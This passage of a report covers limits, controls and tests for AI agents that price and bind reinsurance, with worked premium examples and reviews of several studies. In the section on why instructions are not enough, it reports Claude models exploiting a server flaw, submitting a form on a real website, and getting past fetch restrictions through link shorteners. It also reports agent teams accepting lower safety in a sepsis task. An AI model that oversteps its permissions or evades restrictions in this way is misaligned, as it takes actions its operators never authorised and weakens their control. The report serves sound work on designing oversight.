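| Change the company's loss assumptions or the agent's own limits | An error in every later price | Not for signed treaties | Ten years or more | None |

The catastrophe analyst needs to give separate approval for an agent to fill in missing construction types, even though the task looks clerical, because the underwriter won't be able to tell from the finished quote that the agent guessed.

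The last row is easy to overlook because changing a setting doesn't immediately commit the company to anything. Vertafore, an American insurance software company, sells an agent that turns a plain-language request into a new configuration for an insurance programme. According to Beinsure's *Insurtech Vertafore launches Digital Underwriter AI agents for MGAs* (2026), staff review, preview and test the proposed configuration before saving it. A reinsurer should ask for at least these checks, and should give the agent that prices treaties no access to the settings.

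### A small facultative risk

Suppose a cedent insures a furniture factory for $20m and wants facultative cover. One reinsurer has already agreed a premium of $60,000 for the whole risk, and the broker offers a second reinsurer a 10% share. The second reinsurer would receive $6,000 and could lose at most $2m.

A review by an experienced underwriter might cost $300 a file. If one file in ten is underpriced by 20%, and each of those should have brought in $7,500, the shortfall is $1,500 on each underpriced file, or an average of $150 across all files. Reviewing every file would therefore cost twice what it could save, even if the underwriter caught every error.

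Errors also show up sooner here. A portfolio of 1,000 such factories, each with a 1% chance of a serious fire in a year, should have about ten fires a year. Fifteen fires in one year could be bad luck, since chance alone would produce at least that many about one year in twelve. But 45 fires in three years, when 30 are expected, would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The reinsurer learns within a few years that its estimate is wrong, though a weekly sample of files would be a better way to find out.

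Letting the agent bind this risk alone is defensible if the systems around it cap each share at $2m and each term at 12 months, allow only listed occupations and countries, and limit the total across the portfolio. These controls would not make it defensible for the hurricane layer, because one error there can cost 25 times as much and claims are too infrequent to reveal it in time.

### How reinsurers limit the people who bind for them

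Reinsurers already set limits like these for their own staff. An underwriting authority letter lists the classes of business and territories in which an underwriter may sign alone, the largest line (share of one risk) the underwriter may accept, and what must be referred to someone senior. A letter might allow lines of up to $10m on commercial property in western Europe but require referral of any site that stores explosives.

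Under delegated authority, an insurer permits another party to act for it in underwriting or claims, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Delegated Authority* page. Lloyd's calls a firm with underwriting authority a coverholder, and the association says such business makes up more than 33% of Lloyd's premium. Lloyd's *Code of Practice* (2017) also covers line slips and consortia, in which one managing agent (the firm that runs a syndicate) binds cover on behalf of others.

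The contract between insurer and coverholder is called a binding authority agreement. Lloyd's Europe's *Binding Authority Wordings* explains that this contract delegates authority and is separate from the insurance contracts the coverholder later signs. The agreement typically sets the kinds of risk, the largest limit, the territory and the longest policy period the coverholder may accept. According to Insurance Business' *binding authority* page, the insurer then monitors the coverholder through audits, performance reviews and bordereaux, which are regular lists of the risks bound and the claims paid.

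These controls don't always work on people either. A coverholder can stay within every written limit and still charge too little. LCP's *PRA regulatory priorities for general insurers 2026* reports the PRA's view that growth in delegated business in the London market was increasing the risk of inadequate pricing and reserving, and that firms should have a credible plan for leaving unprofitable arrangements.

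Several of the controls suit software better than they suit people. A system can refuse every line above a $2 million limit, even if the excess is one dollar. It can update the total counted against an aggregate cap with each new contract, whereas a coverholder's bordereau may arrive a month later. A territory limit also works well in software if the system checks the property's coordinates rather than the address of the policyholder's head office.

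Limits on class of business are harder to enforce. An agent might read a survey report and classify the site as a furniture factory. When the system checks that class against the permitted list, it relies on the agent's own reading, which may have missed that the factory also stores lithium batteries. The reinsurer needs an occupation code from another source, or a rule that sends unclear cases to a person.

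An auditor can examine all of an agent's files instead of a sample, but cannot usefully interview it as they could a coverholder's underwriter. When asked why a risk seemed acceptable, a language model will produce a plausible reason that may have had nothing to do with the decision. A reinsurer can stop using an agent much faster than it can terminate a coverholder, because software has no notice period, but it then needs people to take over the work.

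Other controls on coverholders do not carry over to agents. Many coverholders earn a profit commission, so bad business costs them money, and they have a licence and a reputation to protect. A good coverholder will call the insurer about a risk that the agreement allows but that the insurer probably did not have in mind. A small firm can also bind only so many risks in a day, which limits volume without a written rule. Mistakes differ from one coverholder to another, but copies of an agent are likely to make the same ones. The written limits for an agent therefore have to be tighter than those for a person doing the same job, particularly on volume.

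### Automated following at Lloyd's

The nearest precedent for machine binding is automated following, in which an algorithm takes shares of risks that a human lead has already priced. Ki's algorithm decides whether to offer a share and how large. Brit, the Lloyd's insurer that launched Ki, is a nominated lead for every class Ki writes, according to Insurance Business' *Brit outpaces Lloyd's on returns after Ki Financial separation*. By mid-2026, brokers could access the capacity of six syndicates through Ki's platform.

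The lead underwriter is an important safeguard because a person who is also putting capital at risk has read the submission and agreed the price. A fault in the algorithm can make Ki take too large a share of a badly priced risk, but it cannot make the price worse.

Ki's loss record now covers several years. The usual measure is the combined ratio, which is claims and expenses as a percentage of premium. A ratio under 100% means an underwriting profit. The 2022 and 2023 figures are for Ki's syndicate and come from Insurance Insider's *Ki 1618 CoR improves to 89.7% in 2023*. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Ki (2026), and the latest come from Mixides (2026), *Ki reports 22% rise in adjusted profit for H1'26 and improved CoR*.

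| Period | Combined ratio | Without the one-off costs of becoming a separate company |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 96.5% | n/a |
| 2023 | 89.7% | n/a |
| 2024 | 98.2% | 95.2% |
| 2025 | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| First half of 2026 | 88.2% | 85.4% |

Ki made an underwriting profit in every period, but it did worse than its market. Lloyd's (2026) reported a combined ratio of 87.6% for the whole market in 2025 and 86.9% in 2024. Even without the one-off costs, Ki's ratio was 3.7 percentage points higher in 2025 and 8.3 points higher in 2024.

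The gap is not a clean measure of the algorithm's performance. Ki's ratio includes the cost of building its platform, and the results announcement does not separate expenses from claims. Ki also writes a different kind of business through programmes and facilities, in which an insurer typically agrees in advance to accept a whole stream of risks. These brought in $119.6m of the $877m of premium in Ki Syndicate 1618's *Report and Accounts 2023*. The record does support the conclusion that an algorithm can commit about a billion dollars of premium a year, at prices set by people, without disastrous results.

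That is weaker support for an agent that sets its own prices or relies on a language model to read the submission. Market conditions are also changing. Araullo (2026), in *Ki posts major profit jump in first year as standalone insurer*, warned that a softening market, in which prices fall, could test the model. If leads cut their prices by 20%, a follower without a minimum price of its own will cut its prices too. An automated follower therefore needs to calculate its own technical premium and decline any risk priced too far below it.

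When AIG announced Syndicate 2479, it said agents would retrieve data and evaluate how well the programmes of Amwins, an American distributor of specialty insurance, fitted the syndicate's risk appetite. The syndicate's premium comes from Amwins' delegated business. By February 2026, AIG had done some of this work. Zaffino told analysts that it had used language models to match the characteristics of Amwins' business to the syndicate's appetite, according to AlphaStreet's *American International Group Inc Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The syndicate is sometimes mentioned as a further step towards machine binding, but neither account describes an agent binding business, and on the four-level scale this work is a recommendation about a portfolio.

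On the same call, Zaffino said AIG was building an "orchestration layer" that would assign each agent its responsibilities and determine when it starts, what information it can access, how it passes work on and when it needs more human oversight. This is close to an authority letter for software. The design also includes critic agents, which challenge the other agents and the underwriters. Critics may well catch mistakes, but they can't replace limits, because a critic built on the same model as the agent it checks can misread a clause in the same way.

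### Why instructions are not enough

The simplest way to limit an agent is to tell it, in its written instructions, never to quote more than $2m. The model processes that instruction along with all its other input, including a submission written by someone outside the company. It will usually comply, but it may read a coverage limit of "5,000" as dollars when the table is in thousands, and so quote $5m while treating the quote as within its limit.

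Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how, during tests and internal work, its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. The real-world impact was minimal. The instructions for the form task banned logins, purchases and "anything destructive" but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic found the submission in its logs 72 days later, going by the dates in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

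A reinsurer's instructions will have gaps like that one. An instruction not to bind any treaty does not obviously forbid replying "terms agreed" to a broker's email, which the broker may treat as acceptance. (Whether the reinsurer is then bound is a legal question, and a later section deals with it.)

An agent's limits should be enforced by the systems it calls. An agent acts by sending requests to other programs, such as the pricing tool, the quoting system and the email server. When the quoting system receives a request, it can look up the agent's authority in a table that the agent cannot edit and refuse any request that exceeds it. This check does not depend on how the agent arrived at the request. Similarly, an agent with no login to the signing platform cannot sign a treaty, even if text in a submission leads it to try.

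Such a check works only if its figures are right. If the agent enters the contract limit, a misread "5,000" will pass. The system should take the limit from the contract record, with its currency and units, and calculate the technical premium itself. It should also add up all lines on the same property. Otherwise an agent that cannot place one line of $5m could place three of less than $2m each. Anthropic reported that Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, so a restriction outside the model can also fail if the agent can rephrase its request.

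Some dangerous actions, such as sending an email that reveals another cedent's prices, are hard to limit with a number. A company can guard against these by putting a second model between the agent and its tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A classifier will miss some cases, so it should supplement the fixed limits. Anthropic also found that models had made use of mistakes in how staff configured the test environments, though without compromising any outside systems. A reinsurer should therefore test its limits by attempting actions they should block, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the configuration.

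### Aggregate limits

An agent can stay within its limit on every contract and still take the company far beyond its risk appetite. Suppose the facultative agent may accept up to $2m on any one building, and the reinsurer is willing to lose $60m in one region from a storm expected once in 200 years. If that storm would destroy 40% of the insured value on average, each $2m acceptance in the region adds $0.8m to the loss, and 75 of them bring it to $60m. At 15 acceptances a day, the agent gets there in five working days. If the portfolio manager sees only a monthly report, the agent may have accepted 300 by then, which would lose $240m in the same storm.

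The binding system therefore has to keep a running total for each region and refuse the 76th line. It should also keep totals for each cedent, each class and each day's volume. The daily total is useful even when the risks are spread out, because it gives people time to notice a problem.

Open quotes make it harder to track how much capacity remains. If $2m is left and two copies of the agent each check the total before quoting, both will find enough capacity and together they may commit $4m. The system can avoid this by reserving capacity when it issues a quote and releasing it when the quote expires. Where brokers accept only one quote in four, reserving the full amount would leave much of the capacity unused. The company can instead reserve part of each line, make every quote conditional on capacity remaining, and check the total again at acceptance.

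The totals also depend on knowing where the buildings are. LCP reports that the PRA, after reviewing exposure management across the London market, expected a number of firms to improve their data quality. If the agent itself enters the locations, misreading an address will distort both the price and the total meant to limit the damage from such errors.

The effects of small recommendations can add up across a portfolio. An agent that proposes slightly favourable assumptions when roof types are missing from the data might lower each price by 3%, too little for any underwriter to question. Across €400m of premium, the company would be short by about €12m a year. Limits on individual contracts won't catch this, so someone has to compare the agent's assumptions across the whole portfolio. The company should also set a maximum for how far those assumptions may move prices in total before a person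 reviews them.

### Stopping the agent and withdrawing its quotes

Closing the agent's program may not stop its work. Emails may be waiting in a queue, other agents may be acting on its output, and brokers may be holding quotes that they can still accept. A stop procedure has to deal with all of these, in roughly this order:

1. Revoke the agent's logins to the quoting, signing, payment and email systems, and freeze anything waiting to go out.
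2. Switch off acceptance on the platform, so that a broker who clicks on an open quote reaches a person.
3. Take the list of open quotes from the quoting system, not from the agent, and send withdrawal notices, beginning with the largest.
4. Identify the contracts bound since the fault began and have underwriters review them.
5. Hand urgent renewals to people who have the authority and the time to deal with them.

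The number of open quotes depends mainly on how long each one lasts. An agent that issues 60 quotes a day, each valid for 30 days (about 21 working days), may have as many as 1,260 open at once. At $2m each, that is about $2.5bn of cover that brokers could accept while the company is trying to withdraw it. If quotes last only five working days, the maximum is 300 quotes and $600m. A short validity period has few drawbacks and makes every later step easier.

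The company should decide in advance what will stop the agent. Some triggers can be automatic, such as a daily volume far above normal or a burst of requests that the quoting system refuses. Another is a sudden rise in the share of quotes that brokers accept, which may mean that human underwriters have started declining the same risks. A storm approaching the coast should also stop new business there. Insurers commonly suspend binding then, and an agent without a weather feed would keep selling hurricane cover at the ordinary price.

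Any underwriter or claims manager who sees something wrong should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, since a mistaken stop usually wastes only a few hours' work. Only someone more senior, who has seen an explanation of the fault, should be able to restart it. The company should also rehearse the procedure before the January renewals, using real logins and a test broker account, and measure how long after the stop a broker can still accept any of the agent's quotes.

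## Testing how an agent reads a treaty and sets a price

Limits on an agent cap the size of a wrong quote, but they don't detect the error. For example, the contract for the layer of $50m above $50m might exclude flood in its main text, while an endorsement (an amendment attached to the contract) twelve pages later restores cover for floods caused by a named storm. An agent that misses the endorsement runs the catastrophe model for wind alone and gets a 3% chance of a total loss. With flood included, storms exhaust the layer in 500 of the 10,000 simulated years, so the true probability is 5%.

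Expected loss is then $2.5m instead of $1.5m. Adding $1.5m for capital and allowing for expenses gives a premium of $4.44m, so the agent's quote of $3.33m is 25% too low. At that price the reinsurer would expect to earn $0.5m a year on $15m of capital, or 3.3%, while its investors want 10%. Every calculation after the misreading is correct, so an underwriter who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error.

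Checking only the final price can miss the error too. If the agent overlooks the flood cover but also allocates $25m of capital instead of $15m, the premium still comes out at the correct $4.44m. On the next treaty, which does exclude flood, the same agent would charge a third too much. The company should therefore test the steps in the order the agent takes them: reading the terms, noticing what is missing, giving the same answer twice, running the catastrophe model and finally setting the price.

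### Reading the terms

To produce the reference answers, two wordings specialists independently list the terms of, say, 200 past treaties, then settle their differences. They record the attachment point, limit, currency, territory, perils, exclusions and the hours clause, which sets how many hours of damage count as one event. If they can't agree on a clause, the company should mark the agent correct only if it refers that clause to a person.

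If reviewers label test cases separately before agreeing on reference labels, their rate of disagreement helps show how good a model's score is. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, checked a model's reading of 100 descriptions of workplace injuries against labels they had agreed together. The model matched 91% of their labels for the injured body part and 83% for the cause. Because they had not labelled the claims separately first, they could not report how often two people would have differed, so 83% could be close to the best possible score or well below it.

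Another experiment tested how well five models extracted solvency ratios, discount rates and financial strength ratings from the annual reports of AXA, Generali and Zurich. The researchers collected 45 reference values from the reports by hand and ran each model 20 times on each combination of company and item. A run passed only if every value matched exactly. All five models passed every run on solvency ratios and discount rates. Three also passed every run on the ratings, but the two smallest passed 66.7% and 71.7% of them.

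The smaller models had the right pages but picked the wrong figure. They gave a debt rating instead of the insurer's financial strength rating, or confused AXA's holding company with its insurance subsidiaries. A treaty can lead to the same kind of error when one page sets out four layers, each with its own limit. Treaties are also harder than these reports in one respect, because a reader may need the endorsement on page 15 to understand an exclusion on page 3.

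Models do much worse on long documents with many conditions. GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, uses 100 professional documents with 4,592 pages of text, tables, footnotes and exclusions. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion experts wrote for that task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that the best result in September 2026 was 33.2%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

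A low error rate on each criterion can produce a pass rate like that. The test has about 13 criteria per document, and a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently, would meet all of them only about a third of the time. Likewise, an agent that reads each of 20 treaty terms correctly 98% of the time will make at least one mistake on about a third of its treaties. The company should report the share of treaties with no errors as well as the share of correct terms. It should also record how each error changes the premium, because a plain average counts a misspelt company name and a missed flood endorsement equally.

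The most informative tests use pairs of treaties, such as the example wording and a copy without the endorsement. The agent should list flood as covered in the original and excluded in the copy, and price them at $4.44m and $3.33m respectively. If both prices are the same, the agent has not used the endorsement in its pricing, even if its summary mentions it.

A clean result on a small test is weak evidence. An agent that misreads one exclusion in 20 still has a 5% chance of getting through 60 treaties without a mistake. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the company needs to test the agent on about 300 treaties and find no errors.

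### Noticing what is missing

To test whether an agent notices missing information or guesses at it, the company takes complete submissions and removes the construction types for 4,000 addresses, the hours clause, or the flood endorsement that the list of attachments still mentions. The agent passes if it reports the gap or drafts a question to the broker.

Models differ greatly in how readily they guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a test of factual knowledge in which a model loses points for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. The original had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law and business, and Artificial Analysis now uses a version with 3,000. From the results it calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

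wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A model's wrong guesses can be measured as a share of all the questions it failed to answer correctly. In autumn 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%, and had a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly.

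A company that picks its model on accuracy alone may get one that guesses when it does not know the answer. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), at 57%, but it also had a hallucination rate of 86%. These rates do not carry over directly to treaties, because the models answered from memory, while an agent reading a treaty has the documents in front of it.

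An agent may also guess if the form it fills in requires an answer. Hatzesberger and Nonneman's code required the solvency ratio to be a whole number, so a model could not leave it blank. They recommend telling a model to report when it finds no suitable passage. A treaty form should also allow "not stated" and "unclear" for every term.

The test needs complete submissions as well as incomplete ones. An agent that flagged everything as unclear would find every gap, but it would also send brokers hundreds of needless questions in the last week of December. Underwriters would soon ignore its warnings.

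### Giving the same answer twice

An agent can read the same treaty differently from one run to the next, because language models generate text partly at random. Hatzesberger and Nonneman point out that even with that randomness set to zero, small numerical differences in the computing hardware can change the output.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and ran each question six times on 18 models. From the results, they estimated how often a model is right on a single try and how often it is right on all 16 tries at a group, four per question.

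| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than seven points on single tries and by 29 points when every try has to be right. About four of those points come from questions Opus 5.5 refused to answer. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the figures overstate how often models fail on simple tasks in general. They still show that comparing models on a single run can miss large differences in how consistently they answer correctly.

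On average, about half of the shortfall came from answers that changed between runs. The rest came from questions a model got wrong all six times. Those errors are more dangerous for a treaty, because an agent that misreads the flood clause every time will quote $3.33m in all five runs, and the agreement will make the wrong price look correct.

Repeating the test helps expose errors that vary between runs. If the agent misses the endorsement in one run out of ten, five runs have a 41% chance of exposing the error and 20 runs have an 88% chance. When runs disagree, the agent should send the clause to a person rather than average the prices. The average of $3.33m and $4.44m is $3.89m, which is wrong under either reading.

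A second model from another company is a less independent check than it seems. Kelly and colleagues found that when a question was asked in several versions, different models tended to fail on the same one. For one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few problems. An endorsement whose wording confuses one model may well confuse another.

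The nine best models were right on all 16 tries for 83% to 97% of the text-only groups but for only 64% to 89% of those with images, so scanned contracts and flood maps need their own tests. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% at high reasoning effort and 63.1% at low effort, so a company that tests its agent at high effort and lowers the setting in December to save time or money is pricing its renewals at a setting it hasn't tested.

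### Running the catastrophe model

Once it has the terms, the agent chooses the catastrophe model's settings, including the region, perils, currency and model version, and whether to count storm surge and the rise in building costs after a disaster. A catastrophe analyst should run the same treaties from the same property lists. The company can then compare the agent's settings with the analyst's one by one, which takes very little judgement.

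The agent and the analyst should get identical results if they use the same simulated years, but some difference is normal if each run draws its own. With 10,000 years and a 3% chance of loss, the standard error is about 0.17 percentage points, which moves the example premium by about $95,000, or 3%. Chance could therefore explain a result of 2.8%, but not the gap between 3% and 5%.

Several checks need no analyst. The expected loss to the layer cannot fall if the company doubles every insured value or adds flood to the list of perils, and it cannot rise if the company raises the attachment point. If the list of buildings contains only one, worth $80m, and a storm destroys it, the loss to the layer must be $30m. A check like this takes seconds and will catch a mistake in the units.

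The agent must not be able to find the reference answers. An agent with access to the company's files could copy the result from last year's pricing sheet, but it would then fail on the first new client. Hatzesberger and Nonneman had a team of agents translate two actuarial programs from one programming language to another, and kept the correct results in a file that the translating agent could not see. The translated code varied from run to run, but it passed every numerical test in all 20 runs.

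The agents succeeded partly because they received the error messages from failed tests and could try again. One run needed four corrections. A new treaty has no answer file to test against, so the company should count how often its agent is right at the first attempt.

### Checking the price

The rating formula returns the right technical premium if the agent calls it with the right terms and loss probability instead of doing the calculation itself. The remaining thing to test is the agent's judgement in adjusting for recent losses, setting a provisional charge for capital and proposing a quote.

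The company should run this test twice, first with the experts' terms and the analyst's loss estimate, then with the raw submission. If the agent prices well in the first run and badly in the second, the fault is in how it reads the submission or uses the catastrophe model.

Claims are too rare to show what the right price is, so the best available reference is a set of prices from several actuaries who work without seeing each other's figures or the agent's. If three actuaries price the example layer at $4.2m, $4.4m and $4.7m, an agent's price of $4.5m is as good as theirs, as far as anyone can tell, but a price of $3.33m needs an explanation.

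### ClauseLens: an agent trained to quote

In *ClauseLens*, Dong and Finlay (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to quote reinsurance treaties. In this method, a program tries many actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. The agent receives a description of the cedent and the treaty, and chooses terms such as the quota share, the deductible and the attachment point. Unlike the agents described so far, it does not plan its own steps.

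Before each quote, the system searches a collection of 6,600 clauses for those that apply. About half come from commercial treaties, and most of the rest come from capital and accounting rules. Dong and Finlay wrote 900 to imitate a company's internal rules. The system turns the clauses it finds into numbers and adds these to the description of the treaty. It also removes any action the clauses forbid, so if a clause limits quota shares in Florida to 70%, the agent cannot choose 80%.

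In training, the agent tries to

maximise CVaR₀.₁₀(R), subject to E[dₖ] ≤ εₖ for every type of rule k

R is the total reward, which represents underwriting profit. CVaR₀.₁₀, the conditional value at risk, is the average result in the worst 10% of cases, so the agent gets no credit for doing better in the other 90%. In the second part, dₖ records whether a quote breaks a rule of type k, and εₖ is the breach rate the designers will tolerate.

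Training penalises the agent for breaking rules, and the weight of each rule's penalty changes after each batch of quotes. When a rule's breach rate exceeds its tolerance, the weight rises by twice the excess. For example, if 9% of quotes break a rule with a tolerance of 5%, the weight rises by 0.08. The weight falls when the breach rate is below the tolerance, but never goes below zero.

Dong and Finlay trained the agent on 100,000 simulated quotes, with losses based on past US hurricanes, and tested it on 5,000 new ones. They compared it with fixed terms, a baseline agent that had the same aim but no clauses, and a version of the agent that did not write explanations.

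| Agent | Average return | Worst-10% result | Quotes that break a rule | Explanations supported by the clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | 4.7 | −8.4 | 17.2% | n/a |
| Baseline agent | 5.3 | −6.8 | 9.4% | n/a |
| ClauseLens without explanations | 5.2 | −5.1 | 5.7% | n/a |
| Full ClauseLens | 5.1 | −4.9 | 4.6% | 88.2% |

Compared with the baseline, breaches fell by 51% and results in the worst 10% of cases improved by 28%, though the average return was slightly lower. Most of the improvement came from adding the clauses and removing forbidden actions. This is good evidence for building rules into the system rather than leaving an agent to learn them through penalties.

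The drop in breaches from 5.7% to 4.6% in the last step of the table is harder to explain, because the program that writes the explanations does not choose the quotes. The difference may come from chance variation between training runs. If so, it's unclear whether the design reliably meets its 5% target, since only the full version did.

A breach rate of 4.6% of quotes is also high for a reinsurer. Removing forbidden actions works only if the search finds the relevant clause, and it found 91.1% of the clauses that experts had marked as relevant. Dong and Finlay found that 70% of the remaining breaches involved clauses that overlapped or applied only in part, like the flood exclusion and endorsement in the example treaty.

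The simulator is synthetic and treats each treaty as a separate episode. Cedents do not react to quotes, and there are no competitors. Dong and Finlay also trained and tested the agent in the same simulated world, so a mistake in the hurricane assumptions would distort both training and testing without showing up in the results. They do not list the premium among the agent's choices. Their results are evidence about choosing terms within rules, but do not show whether an agent can tell a $3.33m layer from a $4.44m one.

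The explanations also have problems. One sample includes the sentence "This quote satisfies Solvency II Article 101 requiring 1-in-200 capital." Article 101 sets the capital requirement for a whole company, so no single quote can satisfy it. A small treaty could push a company below its requirement if the company was already close to it, and a large treaty could leave a company well above it. The sample also includes the claim that a 60% quota share limits "retention exposure", but retention is what the cedent keeps, and the reinsurer takes on 60% of every claim.

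The 88.2% figure measures whether the retrieved clauses support an explanation. An explanation can pass that test and still be wrong about the quote, as this one shows. An expert should therefore check whether explanations are true as well as whether the text supports them. The section on records covers the separate question of whether an explanation reveals what caused a decision.

### R-CMASP: a team of agents with separate roles

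*Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) tested a framework called the Reinsurance Constrained Multi-Agent Simulation Process (R-CMASP), in which language-model agents divide the work as a reinsurer's departments do. One agent reads the treaty, others handle the property data and the catastrophe model, and a pricing agent proposes a rate on line. The capital agent can block a proposal that would breach a solvency limit, and the portfolio agent can object if the company already has too much exposure on the same coast. A governance agent then looks for contradictions between the agents and sends unresolved cases to people.

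Dong generated 500 synthetic treaties. The generator produced each treaty's wording together with a structured list of its terms, so Dong could score the agents' reading exactly. Dong compared the full team of agents with a fixed set of rules, a single language-model agent with the same tools, and the team without its governance and human oversight agents. The figures are normalised averages over three sets of runs.

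| System | Price variance | Return on required capital | Errors in reading terms | Rounds of work | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.19 | n/a | 0.42 |
| Single agent | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 11.2 | 0.31 |
| Full team | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 6.8 | 0.18 |
| Team without governance | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 7.1 | 0.27 |

The full team did best in every column. Dong partly credits the division into roles, but the last row shows that the team without governance misread more terms than the single agent did, 0.16 against 0.14. Dividing the work seems to have made the reading slightly worse, while the checking more than offset this. If the full team's 0.10 means one term in ten, it would still misread an average of two terms in each 20-term treaty, which is far too many.

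Dong describes one treaty in detail, a coastal layer that starts at $50m and excludes storm surge but not flood. The fixed rules misread the exclusion, the single agent wavered between two readings, and the full team got it right. The case illustrates the risk in the example treaty, but one chosen case cannot show how often each system reads such clauses correctly.

Lower price variance is not the same as greater accuracy. The average squared error of a price has two parts:

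mean squared error = bias² + variance

The correct price for the example layer is $4.44m, so an agent that always quotes $3.33m has zero variance but is wrong by $1.11m every time. An agent whose quotes scatter around $4.44m with a standard deviation of $0.3m is far more accurate despite its much higher variance. Every synthetic treaty has a correct price because the simulator produces the losses, but Dong's results do not include how far the quotes were from it.

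Fixed rules have the highest variance in the table, even though they always return the same price for the same inputs. Their prices can only have varied because the treaties or the simulated losses did. The variance measure therefore seems to mix an agent's inconsistency with real differences in risk, and an agent could improve its score by ignoring some of those differences.

The fall in the share of cases sent to people, from 0.31 to 0.18, is also ambiguous. It means about 90 treaties out of 500 instead of 155. Suppose 50 of the 500 contain a serious misreading. The single agent might have sent 45 of those to people and missed five, while the team sent 30 and missed 20. The table would be the same, because Dong did not count the errors that nobody flagged. Dong does say that fewer referrals are a good sign only "at comparable quality". A company that runs this test should plant known errors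 and count how many go unflagged.

### Problems that no agent owns

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that teams of agents are safer than single agents. The researchers gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It was impossible to meet both goals with the data provided, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

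The teams chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. A good result on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave on another.

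To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. They also discovered harmful results less often and were less likely to fix the ones they found. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the safety gap between teams and single agents. Each agent kept to its own part, and none was responsible for the whole. The link between these behaviours and safety was weaker on the news task.

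Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it. All the models came from one company and none of the tasks involved insurance, so these results give a reinsurer a reason to test its own team of agents but don't predict what it will find.

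The finding is consistent with Dong's table. In both experiments, dividing the work without giving any agent responsibility for the whole made some results worse than a single agent's, and adding a role with that responsibility restored them. A governance agent should therefore be able to stop a quote, because one that can only comment resembles the reviewers that Srinivasan and colleagues found unreliable.

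A reinsurer can test for this by planting a contradiction. In the example treaty, the reading agent reports that the contract excludes flood. The reinsurer adds an entry to the loss history showing that it paid a flood claim two years ago under the same wording. Only the pricing agent sees the loss history. A careful actuary would stop and ask why the claim was paid. If the pricing agent carries on because reading the contract is another agent's job, the team fails the test, even though each agent has done its task as instructed.

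### Why the cheapest quote is often too cheap

An agent's estimates can be right on average across a test and the agent can still lose money on the business it wins, because of the winner's curse. When several reinsurers estimate the loss on the same treaty, the one that wins the business is usually the one that underestimated the loss the most.

Suppose five reinsurers quote for the example layer and the broker takes the lowest price. Each quote equals the fair premium of $4.44m plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10% of that premium. The lowest of five such errors averages 1.163 standard deviations below zero, so the winning quote averages $3.93m, 11.6% below the fair premium. After expenses and expected losses, the winner earns about 6.9% on its capital instead of 10%, even though none of the five reinsurers tends to underprice.

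| Number of quotes | Shortfall of the lowest quote, errors of 10% | Shortfall of the lowest quote, errors of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 15.4% | 7.7% |

If all five companies halved their random errors, the shortfall would halve too, which is the best argument for caring about price variance. They could instead each add 13% to their quotes, which would bring the average winning price back to $4.44m, but a company that did so alone would win much less often.

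The effect is smaller in practice than in the table. Cedents consider a reinsurer's financial strength and record of paying claims as well as its price, and several reinsurers usually share a treaty on the same terms. Many companies also use the same catastrophe models, so their errors are not fully independent. This narrows the gap between their quotes, but it also means the quotes can all be too low at once.

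Competition also makes an agent's worst underpricing mistakes more common among the treaties it wins than among those it quotes. An agent with pricing errors of 10% wins one treaty in five against four equally accurate rivals. When it misreads a clause and starts from a price 25% too low, it wins about nine times out of ten. If it does this on 5% of the treaties it quotes, those treaties will make up about a fifth of the ones it wins.

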